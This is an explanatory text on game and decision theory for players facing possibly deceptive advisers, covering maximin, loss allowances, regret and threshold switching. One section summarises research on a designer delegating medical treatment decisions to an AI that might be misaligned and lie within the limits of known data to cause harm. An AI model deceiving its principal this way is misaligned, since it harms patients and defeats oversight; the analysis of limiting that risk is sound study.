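Losses that the player can't reverse also lower the break-even probability, because they add to *l*. Suppose the player would lose 8 by following deceptive advice, and would also lose a job worth 30. The full loss is 38, so the break-even probability is 2/40, or 0.05. The break-even probability rises if the player can undo some of the damage. A car buyer with a right to return the car might recover 6 of the 8, leaving a loss of 2 and a break-even probability of 0.5. Arranging a refund may therefore help the buyer more than trying to work out whether the seller is honest.

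### Why repetition helps less against a deceiver

A player who faces the same choice many times will usually get an average payoff close to the expected payoff. If 5% of the advice is deceptive, following it has a mean payoff of 1.5. The standard deviation, which measures how far the payoff typically is from the mean, is 10 × √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.18. If the rounds are independent, the standard deviation of the average payoff over *n* rounds is 2.18/√*n*.

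| Rounds | Standard deviation of average payoff | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.18 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.22 | about 1 in 50 million |

The *total* becomes more spread out as the rounds go on, with a standard deviation of about 22 after 100 rounds. But the expected total grows faster, reaching 150, so an overall loss becomes very unlikely. Someone who would refuse a single round for fear of losing 8 might reasonably accept a hundred rounds.

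These figures hold only if the rounds are independent, and a deceiver can make them dependent. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the adviser is always honest and a 5% chance that it always deceives. Before play begins, the expected payoff per round is still 1.5. However, a player who follows all the advice will average either 2 or −8 per round, so the standard deviation of the average stays at 2.18 however many rounds there are. The chance of an overall loss stays at 5%, and over 100 rounds that loss would be 800.

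Less extreme cases fall in between. If the payoffs in any two rounds have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over *n* rounds is

2.18 × √[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*]

When ρ is 0.1, this approaches 0.69 as *n* grows. The average is then never more predictable than the average of ten independent rounds, however many rounds are played.

One deceiver can cause losses in many rounds, much as one flood can damage thousands of houses covered by the same insurer. Unlike a flood, a deceiver can also wait for the rounds in which the player has the most to lose. Many small transactions with unconnected parties are therefore much safer than the same number with one party, even if the average rate of deception is the same.

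### Weighing evidence that may be deceptive

An expected-payoff player does not have to follow or refuse every recommendation, since it may see signs that a particular one is deceptive. Signal detection theory, first developed for problems such as telling aircraft from noise on a radar screen, gives a rule for using such signs. The player should refuse when

P(evidence | deceptive) / P(evidence | honest) > (*g*/*l*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*

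The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the advice is deceptive than if it is honest. The right side is the cut-off, which rises with the player's initial trust and falls as the loss from being deceived grows. With a 5% initial chance of deception in the advice game, the cut-off is 0.25 × 19, or 4.75.

Suppose that deceptive advisers evade a direct question 60% of the time and honest ones 10% of the time. Evasion then raises the probability of deception from 5% to 24%, so the player should refuse the advice. A straight answer lowers the probability to about 2.3%. By following the advice only after a straight answer, the player earns 1.55 a round on average instead of 1.5. The gain is small because the player also turns down a tenth of the honest advice.

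The political scientist Robert Axelrod warns in *The rational timing of surprise* (1979) that government leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. In other work that year, he applied signal detection theory to intelligence whose errors are partly random and partly controlled by the opponent. He treated the problem as a two-sided game and asked how a player can best use information that is partly reliable and partly deceptive.

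The opponent's control matters because it changes the likelihood ratio. If deceptive advisers learn to evade the question only 30% of the time, they are three times as likely to evade it as honest advisers, which is below the cut-off of 4.75. The player should then ignore evasions and follow all the advice, which earns 1.5 a round. Refusing advice after an evasion earns only 1.43, because the player turns away as much honest advice as before and catches half as many deceptions. The player has to know how well the other party can fake the evidence, as does the attacker with sensors in Hespanha and colleagues' air strike game, but the player also uses its prior belief about how common deception is, which that attacker does not.

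Biologists use the same theory to model how animals tell dangerous things from harmless ones. A popular version maximises the payoff per encounter. Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, note that critics have called this version too simple and blamed it for wrong predictions. A player facing a deceiver should maximise the payoff per encounter only if one encounter does not affect the next. If following bad advice would end the game, the player has to include the lost future payoffs in *l*, which lowers the cut-off.

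### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

A player can also control how much a deceiver can influence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse this choice for someone who takes medical advice from an AI system. The AI is either aligned, meaning it wants to help, or misaligned, meaning it wants to do as much harm as possible. The user, whom they call the designer, does not know which.

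The designer decides which patients to treat, and gets 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating. From past data, the designer knows what share of patients in each group need treatment. The designer chooses some further attributes of the patients to show the AI, without knowing how these relate to the need for treatment. The AI knows the relationship and reports it. The designer then treats everyone who, according to the report, is at least 50% likely to need treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to match the past data or the designer would detect the lie.

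Suppose that 30% of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer would treat nobody and get 0. If the designer shows the AI an attribute that separates 10% of the patients from the rest, an aligned AI may pick out 10% who all need treatment, for a payoff of 0.1. A misaligned AI may get the designer to treat 10% who don't need it, for −0.1. The misaligned AI cannot get the other 90% treated, because it would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only 30% of all patients do.

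Fudenberg and Liang suppose that the designer puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best case. One interpretation is that α is the probability that the AI is misaligned. Showing the AI an attribute that separates a share *q* of the patients, up to the 30% who need treatment, then has an expected payoff of

(1 − α)*q* − α*q* = (1 − 2α)*q*

If α is below 1/2, the designer should make *q* as large as possible, and if α is above 1/2, it should show the AI nothing. The threshold follows from the break-even rule, since the possible gain and loss are equal. At a 5% chance of misalignment, full trust has an expected payoff of 0.27. The same policy is best whenever fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of each group need treatment.

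In between, a misaligned AI can do more damage. If 40% of patients need treatment and an attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, the smaller group might contain exactly the patients who need it. An aligned AI would report this, and the designer would get a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer would treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and get −0.6.

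A designer limited to full trust or none would break even at α = 0.4. But it can also hedge by choosing an attribute that separates just under 20% of the patients, which holds both the possible gain and the possible loss to about 0.2. The best policy then has three parts:

| Weight on the worst case (α) | Best policy | Worst payoff | Best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Full trust | −0.6 | 0.4 |
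| 1/3 to 1/2 | Hedge | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Above 1/2 | No information for the AI | 0 | 0 |

Among patient groups in the middle range, the designer should start hedging in those where the need for treatment is furthest from 50%. Hedging gives up less there because the AI can still be useful for a larger share of the patients.

The designer can do better if it knows something about how informative an attribute could be. Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, and that the AI is as likely to be misaligned as aligned. The designer can then expect no gain from using the AI under the simpler policy. Fudenberg and Liang show that it should instead choose an attribute that might single out patients who certainly need treatment, but could never identify a group in which fewer than about 16% need it. The designer then loses about 0.67 for each patient treated on a misaligned AI's advice, and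 still gains 1 for each patient treated on an aligned AI's advice. Its expected payoff rises to about 0.027 per patient in the population because the possible loss is smaller, although its belief about the AI has not changed.

The model is limited to a single decision, so the AI cannot build up trust and exploit it later. It also assumes that the attributes are as useful as possible in the best case and as damaging as possible in the worst. If an aligned AI often had little to learn from them, the gain from trust would be smaller, and the designer should give up on the AI at a lower probability of misalignment.

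### Players who reason about the deception

*When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (Nguyen and Xu, 2022) compares responses to deception in experiments. The deceiver is now the defender, who protects each target with some probability but can make that probability look slightly higher or lower to the attacker. For example, wildlife rangers can hide from poachers or hire villagers to make patrols look more frequent.

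An "ignorant" attacker believes what it sees. A maximin attacker assumes each target is as heavily protected as appearances allow, and attacks the one with the highest payoff on that assumption. An equilibrium attacker works out how a defender would behave if each side reasoned fully about the other. In the equilibrium that Nguyen and Xu construct, this attacker attacks each target with a fixed probability, whatever the defender displays.

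The main results are for games with 100 targets, averaged over 200 random games for each setting. The defender could distort the apparent protection of each target by up to 5 percentage points in some games and up to 15 in others. Both the ignorant and the maximin attackers earned significantly less than they would have against an honest defender. The maximin attacker lost less than the ignorant one, and substantially less when the defender could distort more. The equilibrium attacker earned as much as it would have without deception, and the defender did worse than if it had been honest.

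A small example shows how maximin can fail. There are two targets and one guard, and the attacker gets 1 for hitting an unguarded target and −1 for hitting a guarded one. The defender guards target A 60% of the time and B 40%, but makes the split look like 45% and 55%. The ignorant attacker strikes A and averages −0.2. The maximin attacker allows for a distortion of up to 15 points, so it assumes A could be guarded up to 60% of the time and B up to 70%. It therefore also strikes A and averages −0.2. An attacker who tossed a coin to choose a target would average 0.

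This maximin attacker uses a cruder rule than the maximin strategy defined earlier. It considers the worst case for each target separately, although one guard cannot protect A 60% of the time and B 70%. It also commits to a single target. If it accounted for the limit on guards and could randomise, its maximin strategy would be to toss the coin. By the minimax theorem, the attacker's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game is a maximin strategy. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against adding a safety margin to each estimate and then acting predictably, but much weaker evidence against maximin itself.

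These results also limit the case for maximising expected payoff. The ignorant attacker maximised its expected payoff given its beliefs, yet it did worst of all. The equilibrium attacker succeeded because its beliefs took account of the defender's reasons to deceive.

### Maximin against equilibrium play

Even players with correct beliefs about each other, as in a Nash equilibrium, do not always end up better off than maximin players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, compare equilibrium play with what happens when both players use maximin in games where their interests partly overlap. In their first example, each player has three actions and the game looks the same to both. A player's payoffs are:

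| | Other plays x | Other plays y | Other plays z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Play y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Play z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and they average 5.75 each. The maximin strategy, playing y five-eighths of the time and z three-eighths, guarantees an average of at least 5.5. When both players use it, each averages 6.125. If a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player averages 5.75 and the other 5.625. A population of maximin players would therefore do better than a population of equilibrium players.

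For a player who knows what the other will do, maximin by definition has no higher an expected payoff than a best response. Against a maximin opponent, for example, always playing y earns 7.625 on average, while maximin earns 6.125. But two players who both best-respond can leave each other worse off than two who both play maximin.

Maximin has a clearer advantage when players may fail to coordinate. Hargreaves Heap and Seven describe a game with two equilibria. The players get 4 and 2 in one, and 3 and 5 in the other. If each player aims for a different equilibrium, both get 0. Players who choose between the equilibria at random average 1.75 each, while maximin guarantees each player 2.

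Other games favour equilibrium play. The couple choosing a film, for instance, both do better by agreeing on one than by playing maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has only two actions, mutual maximin can never make both players better off than in every equilibrium. This becomes possible once one player has a third action, but many games of that size have the opposite ranking. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also surveyed all the symmetric three-action games in which payoffs are simple rankings, and found neither approach superior on balance.

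In some games the guarantee costs nothing at all. The following example comes from Harsanyi's earlier work on game theory, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Column plays x | Column plays y |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays x | 3, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Row plays y | 1, 4 | 2, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses x 80% of the time and averages 1.5. By choosing x 25% of the time, it can guarantee the same average whatever the column player does. If the row player keeps to its equilibrium strategy and the column player switches to y, the row player gets only 0.4. As Hargreaves Heap and Seven point out, Harsanyi defended maximin as the rational choice in games of this kind.

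## Acting on a belief while capping the loss in each round

A player can compromise between maximin and the expected-payoff strategy by deciding how far below the security level its worst-case expected payoff may fall, then picking the strategy within that limit that does best on its beliefs. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed this as a change to Wald's minimax rule. Under their rule, the statistician considers only plans whose highest risk exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a given amount, and picks the one with the lowest average risk under a distribution guessed from previous experience.

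Suppose a buyer has records of 200 earlier lots from the same supplier. Under Wald's minimax solution, the buyer ignores the records, and under a Bayes solution, the buyer relies on them completely. Under Hodges and Lehmann's rule, the buyer relies on them only to the extent that the average loss would still be tolerable if the next lot were nothing like the earlier ones.

### Finding the best strategy within a loss allowance

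McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, applied the same idea to players who try to predict an opponent. Maximin does poorly when many opponents are weak. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament of 25 programs, the one that played the maximin strategy of choosing at random came 20th. It broke even on average against every opponent, while better programs beat predictable ones by wide margins. But a program that acts on its predictions can lose heavily to an opponent it has misjudged.

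McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the security level, whatever the opponent does. When ε is zero, only maximin strategies qualify. When ε is as large as the gap between the security level and the worst payoff in the game, every strategy qualifies, so the best one given the player's beliefs is the expected-payoff strategy.

A player can find the best ε-safe strategy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Let *x*ᵢ be the probability that the player chooses action *i*, *b*ⱼ its belief that the other party will choose action *j*, *u*(*i*, *j*) the player's payoff, and *v* the security level. The problem is then:

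maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *u*(*i*, *j*)

subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ *u*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *v* − ε for every *j*

The probabilities *x*ᵢ must also be non-negative and add up to 1. If the other party randomises, the player's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs from that party's individual actions, so one limit for each of those actions is enough.

In the advice game, a player who follows with probability *q* has a worst-case expected payoff of −8*q*, so *q* can be at most ε/8. With an allowance of ε = 0.8, the player follows one recommendation in ten, chosen at random. If 5% of the advice is deceptive, it gains 15 on average over 100 rounds, compared with 150 if it always followed. If all of the advice is deceptive, it loses 80 on average instead of 800. This limit makes sense for a player who suspects that the adviser has manipulated the 5% estimate, but a player who fully trusted the estimate would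 have no reason to accept it.

The cap, like the maximin guarantee, applies only to averages. In the basic advice game, it reduces average gains and losses in the same proportion. A player with more options can often do better. Suppose it can buy insurance that costs 0.8 a round and pays 7.8 if the advice proves deceptive. Insured following then has a payoff of 1.2 if the advice is honest and −1 if it is deceptive, or 1.09 on average at 5% deception. The best strategies are:

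| Loss allowance (ε) | Best strategy | Expected payoff at 5% deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always refuse | 0 |
| 0.5 | Follow with insurance half the time, otherwise refuse | 0.545 |
| 1 | Always follow with insurance | 1.09 |
| 4.5 | Follow with insurance half the time, without it half the time | 1.295 |
| 8 | Always follow without insurance | 1.5 |

With an allowance of 1, the player risks an eighth of what full trust risks but gets almost three-quarters of its expected payoff. Raising the allowance from 1 to 8 adds only 0.41 to the expected payoff. In any game, each extra unit of allowance adds no more than the one before, because the linear program first uses the options that gain the most per unit of risk. A player who only mixed uninsured following with refusal would have an expected payoff of just 0.19 with an allowance of 1.

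Some players care more about an absolute floor, such as not losing money, than about the distance from the security level. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (Zhang and Morsky, 2024) gives an uneven version of matching pennies as an example. The player wins 2 if the coins match. If they differ, the player loses 3 after showing heads or 1 after showing tails. The maximin strategy is to show heads 37.5% of the time, which guarantees an average of 0.125. But a player who only wants to avoid an average loss can show heads anywhere from 33.3% to 40% of the time. A player with this goal who believes the opponent always shows heads should choose 40%, which earns an average of 0.2 if the belief is right and at least 0 if it is wrong.

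### What a false belief costs in matching pennies

Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, calculated how much a player must risk to profit from a belief that may be false. They begin with ordinary matching pennies. Suppose the first player, who wins if the coins match, believes that the opponent always shows heads. The first player plays the best response, heads, with probability λ and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so it shows heads with overall probability (1 + λ)/2.

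If the belief is right, the player earns λ on average. Always showing heads would have earned 1, so the player misses 1 − λ. If the opponent instead always shows tails, the player loses λ on average. The best reply, always showing tails, would have earned 1, so the player falls short by 1 + λ. Li and colleagues call the first gap the missed opportunity and the second the risk.

| λ | Payoff if the belief is right | Payoff if the opponent does the opposite | Missed opportunity | Risk |
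|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Risk here is a form of regret, so it is 1 even for a player who tosses a fair coin and loses nothing on average. The security level is 0 and the worst-case payoff is −λ, so λ is also the player's loss allowance.

The two gaps always add up to 2, and no strategy can make the total smaller. To fall at most 1 − λ short of the best reply when its belief is right, the player has to show heads at least (1 + λ)/2 of the time whenever it holds that belief. Because the player has only its belief to go on, any rule for turning beliefs into actions makes it show heads just as often when the belief is false. Against an opponent who always shows tails, that leaves it at least 1 + λ short of the best reply.

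The player gains less from a weaker belief for the same risk. If the player thinks the opponent shows heads 60% of the time and sets an allowance of ε, the player earns only 0.2ε a round when the belief is right, but still loses ε a round if the opponent always shows tails.

The calculation extends to other games. Let α be the largest payoff in the player's table, ignoring signs, and *v* its security level. By mixing its best response with its maximin strategy in the proportions λ and 1 − λ, a player who rules out no strategy by the opponent can ensure that

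missed opportunity ≤ (1 − λ)(α − *v*)

risk ≤ (1 − λ)(α − *v*) + 2λα

When the security level is zero, these limits are (1 − λ)α and (1 + λ)α. Li and colleagues prove that for any α there is a game in which no strategy can improve on them. Some games, however, allow a better tradeoff than matching pennies does. For example, the player with access to insurance had a much better option than mixing its two extreme strategies.

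Li and colleagues also found the same kind of trade-off in games where each round changes the situation the players face in the next, although their upper and lower limits differ by constant factors. The opponent's type stays fixed in these games, so the results do not cover an adviser who is honest for 60 rounds and then begins to deceive.

### Weighting the belief against the worst case

A player may find it easier to say how much it trusts a belief than to choose a loss allowance. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) considers a player who has studied an old version of a poker program and suspects that the designer has since improved it. The player might expect the new version to play 75% of hands as before but not know how it will play the rest. The player then prepares for an opponent who follows the old model with probability *w*, here 0.75,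 and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. The player's best strategy against this opponent is called a restricted Nash response.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's best play is also the worst case for the player. The restricted Nash response therefore maximises

*w* × (payoff if the belief is right) + (1 − *w*) × (worst-case payoff)

The designer in Fudenberg and Liang's medical example, who puts a weight α on the worst case, makes a similar calculation.

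Johanson and colleagues prove that every restricted Nash response with *w* above zero is also the best ε-safe strategy for some ε. If another strategy had an equally good worst case and did better against the model, it would score higher on the weighted sum, and the player would have chosen it instead. The player therefore gets as much as possible from its belief for the risk it takes, but it cannot set that risk directly. In the advice game with insurance, a player who believes that 5% of the advice is deceptive refuses when *w* is below about 0.48, buys insurance up to about 0.94, and follows the advice without insurance above that. As *w* rises, its worst-case payoff drops from 0 to −1 and then to −8.

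The method works in very large games, where solving directly for the best ε-safe strategy is impractical. Johanson and colleagues applied it to a simplified version of two-player limit Texas Hold'em with about 6.45 billion states, and computed each response in less than a day.

They recorded the play of seven poker programs and computed an approximate best response to each. They then computed restricted Nash responses to the same programs, choosing *w* so that the worst-case loss would be about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. (A player who always folds loses 750.) Their tournament also included a program playing close to a Nash equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is close to maximin. Each cell in the table gives a strategy's winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, first against the program it was built to beat and then on average against the seven other programs in the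 tournament.

| Program modelled | Best response | Restricted Nash response | Near-equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| S1239 | 106 / −11 | 111 / 52 | 70 / 54 |

Best responses lost to most of the programs they were not built for. A60 was so weak that the near-equilibrium strategy beat it comfortably, but every best response built for another program lost to it. The restricted Nash responses kept a large part of the winnings when the model was right and still made a small profit on average when it was wrong, though the near-equilibrium strategy did better in that case. Compared with the near-equilibrium strategy, the restricted Nash response built for A60 won 44 less per hand against the other programs and 489 more against A60.

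A second test used opponents that Johanson and colleagues had not modelled. They gave an adaptive player four restricted Nash responses and let it favour whichever was winning. Against two unfamiliar programs from a 2006 competition, this player won more than the near-equilibrium strategy. An adaptive player with four ordinary best responses did poorly, apparently because each response relied on the quirks of one program. The restricted responses seem to have exploited weaknesses that many programs shared.

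None of these programs was trying to deceive the player about how it would play later. The worst-case figures also come from the simplified game, and those for the real game may be higher. As with a false payoff table, the cap can fail if the player's description of the game is wrong.

### Opponents who are selfish but not hostile

Outside zero-sum games, a self-interested opponent may behave differently from a hostile one. A dishonest car dealer wants the buyer's money but has no reason to spend money just to make the buyer worse off.

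*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) allows for both kinds of opponent. The player assumes that with probability δ the other party will minimise the player's payoff, even if this lowers its own payoff, and that otherwise it will play a best response to the player's strategy. (Ganzfried writes δ as ε, but it is a probability, not a loss allowance.) The player chooses a best response to this mixture. A safe equilibrium exists for every game with finitely many players and actions and every value of δ, though for δ below 1, finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

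Ganzfried's first example is the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for a narrow bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither does, each gets −10. The maximin strategy is always to swerve, which guarantees at least −1. In one Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time. A hostile driver, however, always goes straight. Ganzfried finds that swerving 90% of the time remains a safe equilibrium strategy as long as the probability δ that the other driver is hostile is at most 0.1. If δ is higher, the driver should always swerve.

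In his second example, a defender protects one of three targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The lowest expected payoffs below follow from his payoff table.

| Probability of hostility (δ) | How often the defender protects targets 1, 2 and 3 | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.314 | 31%, 47%, 22% | −3.06 |
| 0.314 to 0.569 | 44%, 37%, 19% | −1.77 |
| Above 0.569 | 61%, 1%, 37% | −0.96 |

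A defender who puts the chance of hostility at 30% plays a strategy whose worst case is 2.1 below the security level of −0.96. Safe equilibrium guarantees that the player's strategy is a best response to the assumed mixture, but it does not limit the player's loss if the opponent is certainly hostile. A defender who must not lose more than 2 on average would also need a payoff floor.

In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini (2017) consider a player who has a prediction of what the opponent will do. The player assumes that the opponent will act as predicted with probability *w*, and will otherwise anticipate the player's strategy and play the best response to it. The player then maximises its expected payoff under these assumptions, using only strategies whose expected payoff is never more than ε below the security level, whatever the opponent does.

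They illustrate the method with a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that also includes Spock and lizard. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, but some pairs of different moves add 0.5 to both players' payoffs and the others subtract 0.5 from both. The security level is 0. Suppose the player predicts rock, which Spock beats:

| Player's strategy | Opponent plays rock | Self-interested opponent | Hostile opponent |
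|---|---|---|---|
| All five moves equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spock 60%, scissors 40% | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Mixing in some scissors makes rock a best reply for a self-interested opponent. At exactly 40% scissors, paper is equally good for the opponent, so the player would use slightly more scissors to ensure that the opponent prefers rock. With an allowance of 1.5, the player chooses this mixture if *w* is below 0.6 and always plays Spock if *w* is higher. At 0.6, the gain of 0.8 from playing Spock instead of the mixture when the prediction is right exactly balances the loss of 1.2 from doing so against a self-interested opponent. With an allowance of zero, the player must use all five moves equally often, regardless of *w*.

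The floor holds against any opponent, even if the player chose *w* badly. The payoff of 0.7 against a self-interested opponent is less secure because the player must know that opponent's payoffs. A deceiver who misrepresents its interests could make scissors look like a safe addition when it is not. Damer and Gini estimate *w* by comparing how well the prediction and self-interest each explain the opponent's past moves, but they do not prove a performance guarantee for that estimate.

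A loss allowance is useless if the other party has a move that hurts the player equally whatever the player does. Suppose the adviser in the advice game could also dismiss the player, which would give the player a payoff of −10. The security level would then be −10, and even a player who followed all the advice would never fall below it. As Damer and Gini point out, a cap on losses then does not rule out any strategy, so the player plays a best response to its prediction.

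### Capping regret instead of the loss

One way around this problem is to cap the player's worst-case regret. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the strategy with the lowest worst-case regret, is usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage. Dismissal doesn't affect this calculation, because the player would get −10 whatever it did, so its regret is zero.

A player of the advice game who follows the advice with probability *q* has an expected regret of 2(1 − *q*) if the advice is honest and 8*q* if it is deceptive. The player minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, at *q* = 0.2, which keeps expected regret to at most 1.6. If honest advice gains *g* and deceptive advice loses *l*, the same calculation gives *q* = *g*/(*g* + *l*), which is also the break-even probability of deception. A player who trusts no estimate of *p* can therefore still take some account of the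 value of honest advice.

In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) compared maximising worst-case payoff with minimising regret when training AI agents to work with unfamiliar partners. Training for the highest worst-case payoff can fail if some partners make a good result impossible. The training then concentrates on those partners, and the agent learns nothing because all its strategies do equally badly with them. Training to minimise regret avoids this by concentrating on partners with whom the agent could do much better.

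The first experiment used three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The training partners were nine simple policies, including always cooperating, always defecting and copying the other player's last move.

| Training target | Average payoff | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret |
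|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Highest average payoff | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

The agent trained for worst-case payoff practised only against a partner who always defected. It never learned how to respond to a partner who cooperated, which explains its high regret. The agent trained on regret gave up 0.74 of the worst-case payoff to reduce its worst-case regret by more than half.

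The result did not hold in a second experiment, in which two agents cooked and delivered soup together. On a set of outside test scenarios, the agent trained for worst-case payoff scored 274 on average, against 207 for the one trained on regret. It also had the lower worst-case regret, 118 against 187. Calculating regret requires the best possible result with each partner, which takes a lot of computation to find in a complex game. Villin and colleagues also assumed that no partner could make the agent's choices irrelevant, and a guaranteed minimum payoff is a reasonable target when that assumption holds.

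Neither experiment included partners who set out to deceive. Limiting regret gives weaker protection against a deceiver, because a missed gain adds as much regret as a loss of the same size. In the advice game, a minimax-regret player loses an average of 1.6 a round to an adviser who always deceives, while a maximin player loses nothing.

### Why a fixed cap fails over many rounds

Even a small cap on the loss in each round can allow a large total loss. With an allowance of 0.8 in the advice game, a player who keeps believing a deceptive adviser loses 80 on average over 100 rounds and 800 over 1,000. The player may notice the deception and change its belief, but McCracken and Bowling point out that this does not help against an opponent who can predict the change. In matching pennies, such an opponent can win the whole allowance in every round.

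The player could set a limit on its total loss and divide it equally among the rounds. If it is willing to lose 40 on average over 100 rounds of the advice game, its allowance is 0.4 a round, and it can follow 5% of the advice. At a 5% rate of deception, its expected gain over the 100 rounds is 7.5. Over 1,000 rounds, the allowance falls to 0.04 a round and the expected total gain is still 7.5, compared with 1,500 for a player who follows all the advice.

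McCracken and Bowling conclude that a player with a fixed allowance gives up part of what it could win from a predictable opponent, while a clever opponent can still exploit it. They therefore adjust the allowance, ε, after each round according to how well the player has done.

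## Switching to a loss-limiting strategy after a set loss

A player who divides a loss limit equally among the rounds gives up some payoff for protection in every round, including those in which the adviser is honest. The player could instead use threshold switching, which means following all the advice, tracking its actual losses, and no longer following the advice once they reach the limit.

### The rule and the bound on losses

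A player who adopts the rule has to settle five things in advance:

1. How it plays at first. This is usually the expected-payoff strategy.
2. What counts as a loss. The simplest measure is the running total of payoffs, in which gains offset losses. If the security level isn't zero, the player counts how far its total has fallen below what maximin would have guaranteed by then.
3. The limit, *L*.
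4. The loss-limiting strategy it plays once its losses reach the limit.
5. Whether it ever goes back to the first strategy. Under the basic rule it does not.

Let *l* be the most the player can lose in one round, and let *T* be the first round after which its running total is −*L* or lower. One round earlier the total was still above −*L*, and round *T* lowered it by at most *l*. At the moment of the switch, therefore,

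running total > −(*L* + *l*)

If the loss-limiting strategy never loses anything, the player's total cannot fall after the switch. The overall loss is therefore less than the limit plus the largest possible loss in one round, however many rounds remain.

The proof holds however the other party behaves, even if it knows the rule. A deceiver can build up the player's total with honest advice and later make the player lose those gains, but it cannot push the total below this floor.

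If the loss-limiting strategy is randomised, its floor applies only to the average payoff. Suppose a player of matching pennies switches to tossing a fair coin when it is 16 behind, with 100 rounds to go. Its expected final total is −16, but it has more than a one-in-six chance of losing at least another 10.

### The advice game with a limit of 16

Suppose the player follows all advice until its running total is −16 or lower, and then refuses all advice for good. An adviser who always deceives triggers the switch after two rounds, and the player loses 16. An adviser who gives one honest recommendation before deceiving can raise the loss to 22, as the total goes from 2 to −6, −14 and −22. This is the largest possible loss, because all the payoffs are even numbers, so the total before the final deception is at least −14, and a deception lowers it by 8.

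An honest adviser can also trigger the switch by making mistakes. Suppose it errs in 5% of rounds, independently, and the player loses 8 each time, as with a deception. Errors in both of the first two rounds would cause a false alarm. After that, a false alarm becomes less likely because the player's total rises by an average of 1.5 a round.

Lundberg's inequality puts an upper limit on the chance that a false alarm ever happens. The Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg developed it to estimate the risk that an insurer's reserves will run out. To apply it here, give each running total *S* a score of *z*^(−*S*/2), where *z* is a number above 1. The score starts at 1. Good advice adds 2 to the total, which divides the score by *z*, and an error subtracts 8, which multiplies the score by *z*⁴. Now choose *z* so that the score stays the same on average from one round to the next:

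0.95/*z* + 0.05*z*⁴ = 1

The only positive solution other than *z* = 1 is about 1.734. A total of −16 has a score of *z*⁸, or about 82, and lower totals have higher scores. Since the average score stays at 1, the chance that it ever reaches 82 is at most 1/82, or about 1.2%.

The true figure is lower, about 0.76%, because the total often jumps past −16 instead of landing on it. After a false alarm, the player forgoes an expected payoff of 1.5 for each round it misses. Over 100 rounds, the risk of false alarms reduces the average gain from 150 to about 149.

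| Strategy over 100 rounds | Average total if an honest adviser errs 5% of the time | Average total if the adviser always deceives | Worst possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 150 | −800 | −800 |
| Follow a random tenth of the advice | 15 | −80 | −800 |
| Follow, then refuse from −16 | About 149 | −16 | −22 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Threshold switching does much better than the fixed cap from the previous section, which limits the player to a random tenth of the advice. Switching restricts the player only after its losses reach the threshold, rather than in anticipation of losses that might not happen.

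The rule can even raise the average total. Against the earlier adviser, who has a 5% chance of always deceiving and is otherwise always honest, the −16 rule cuts the largest possible loss over 100 rounds from 800 to 16, which raises the average total from 150 to 189.2. After two losses, the player knows the adviser is deceptive and can use that information in the remaining 98 rounds.

Choosing a limit means trading losses to a deceiver against false alarms:

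| Limit | Loss to an adviser who always deceives | Worst possible total | Lundberg's upper limit on false alarms | Actual chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | −14 | 11% | 7.9% |
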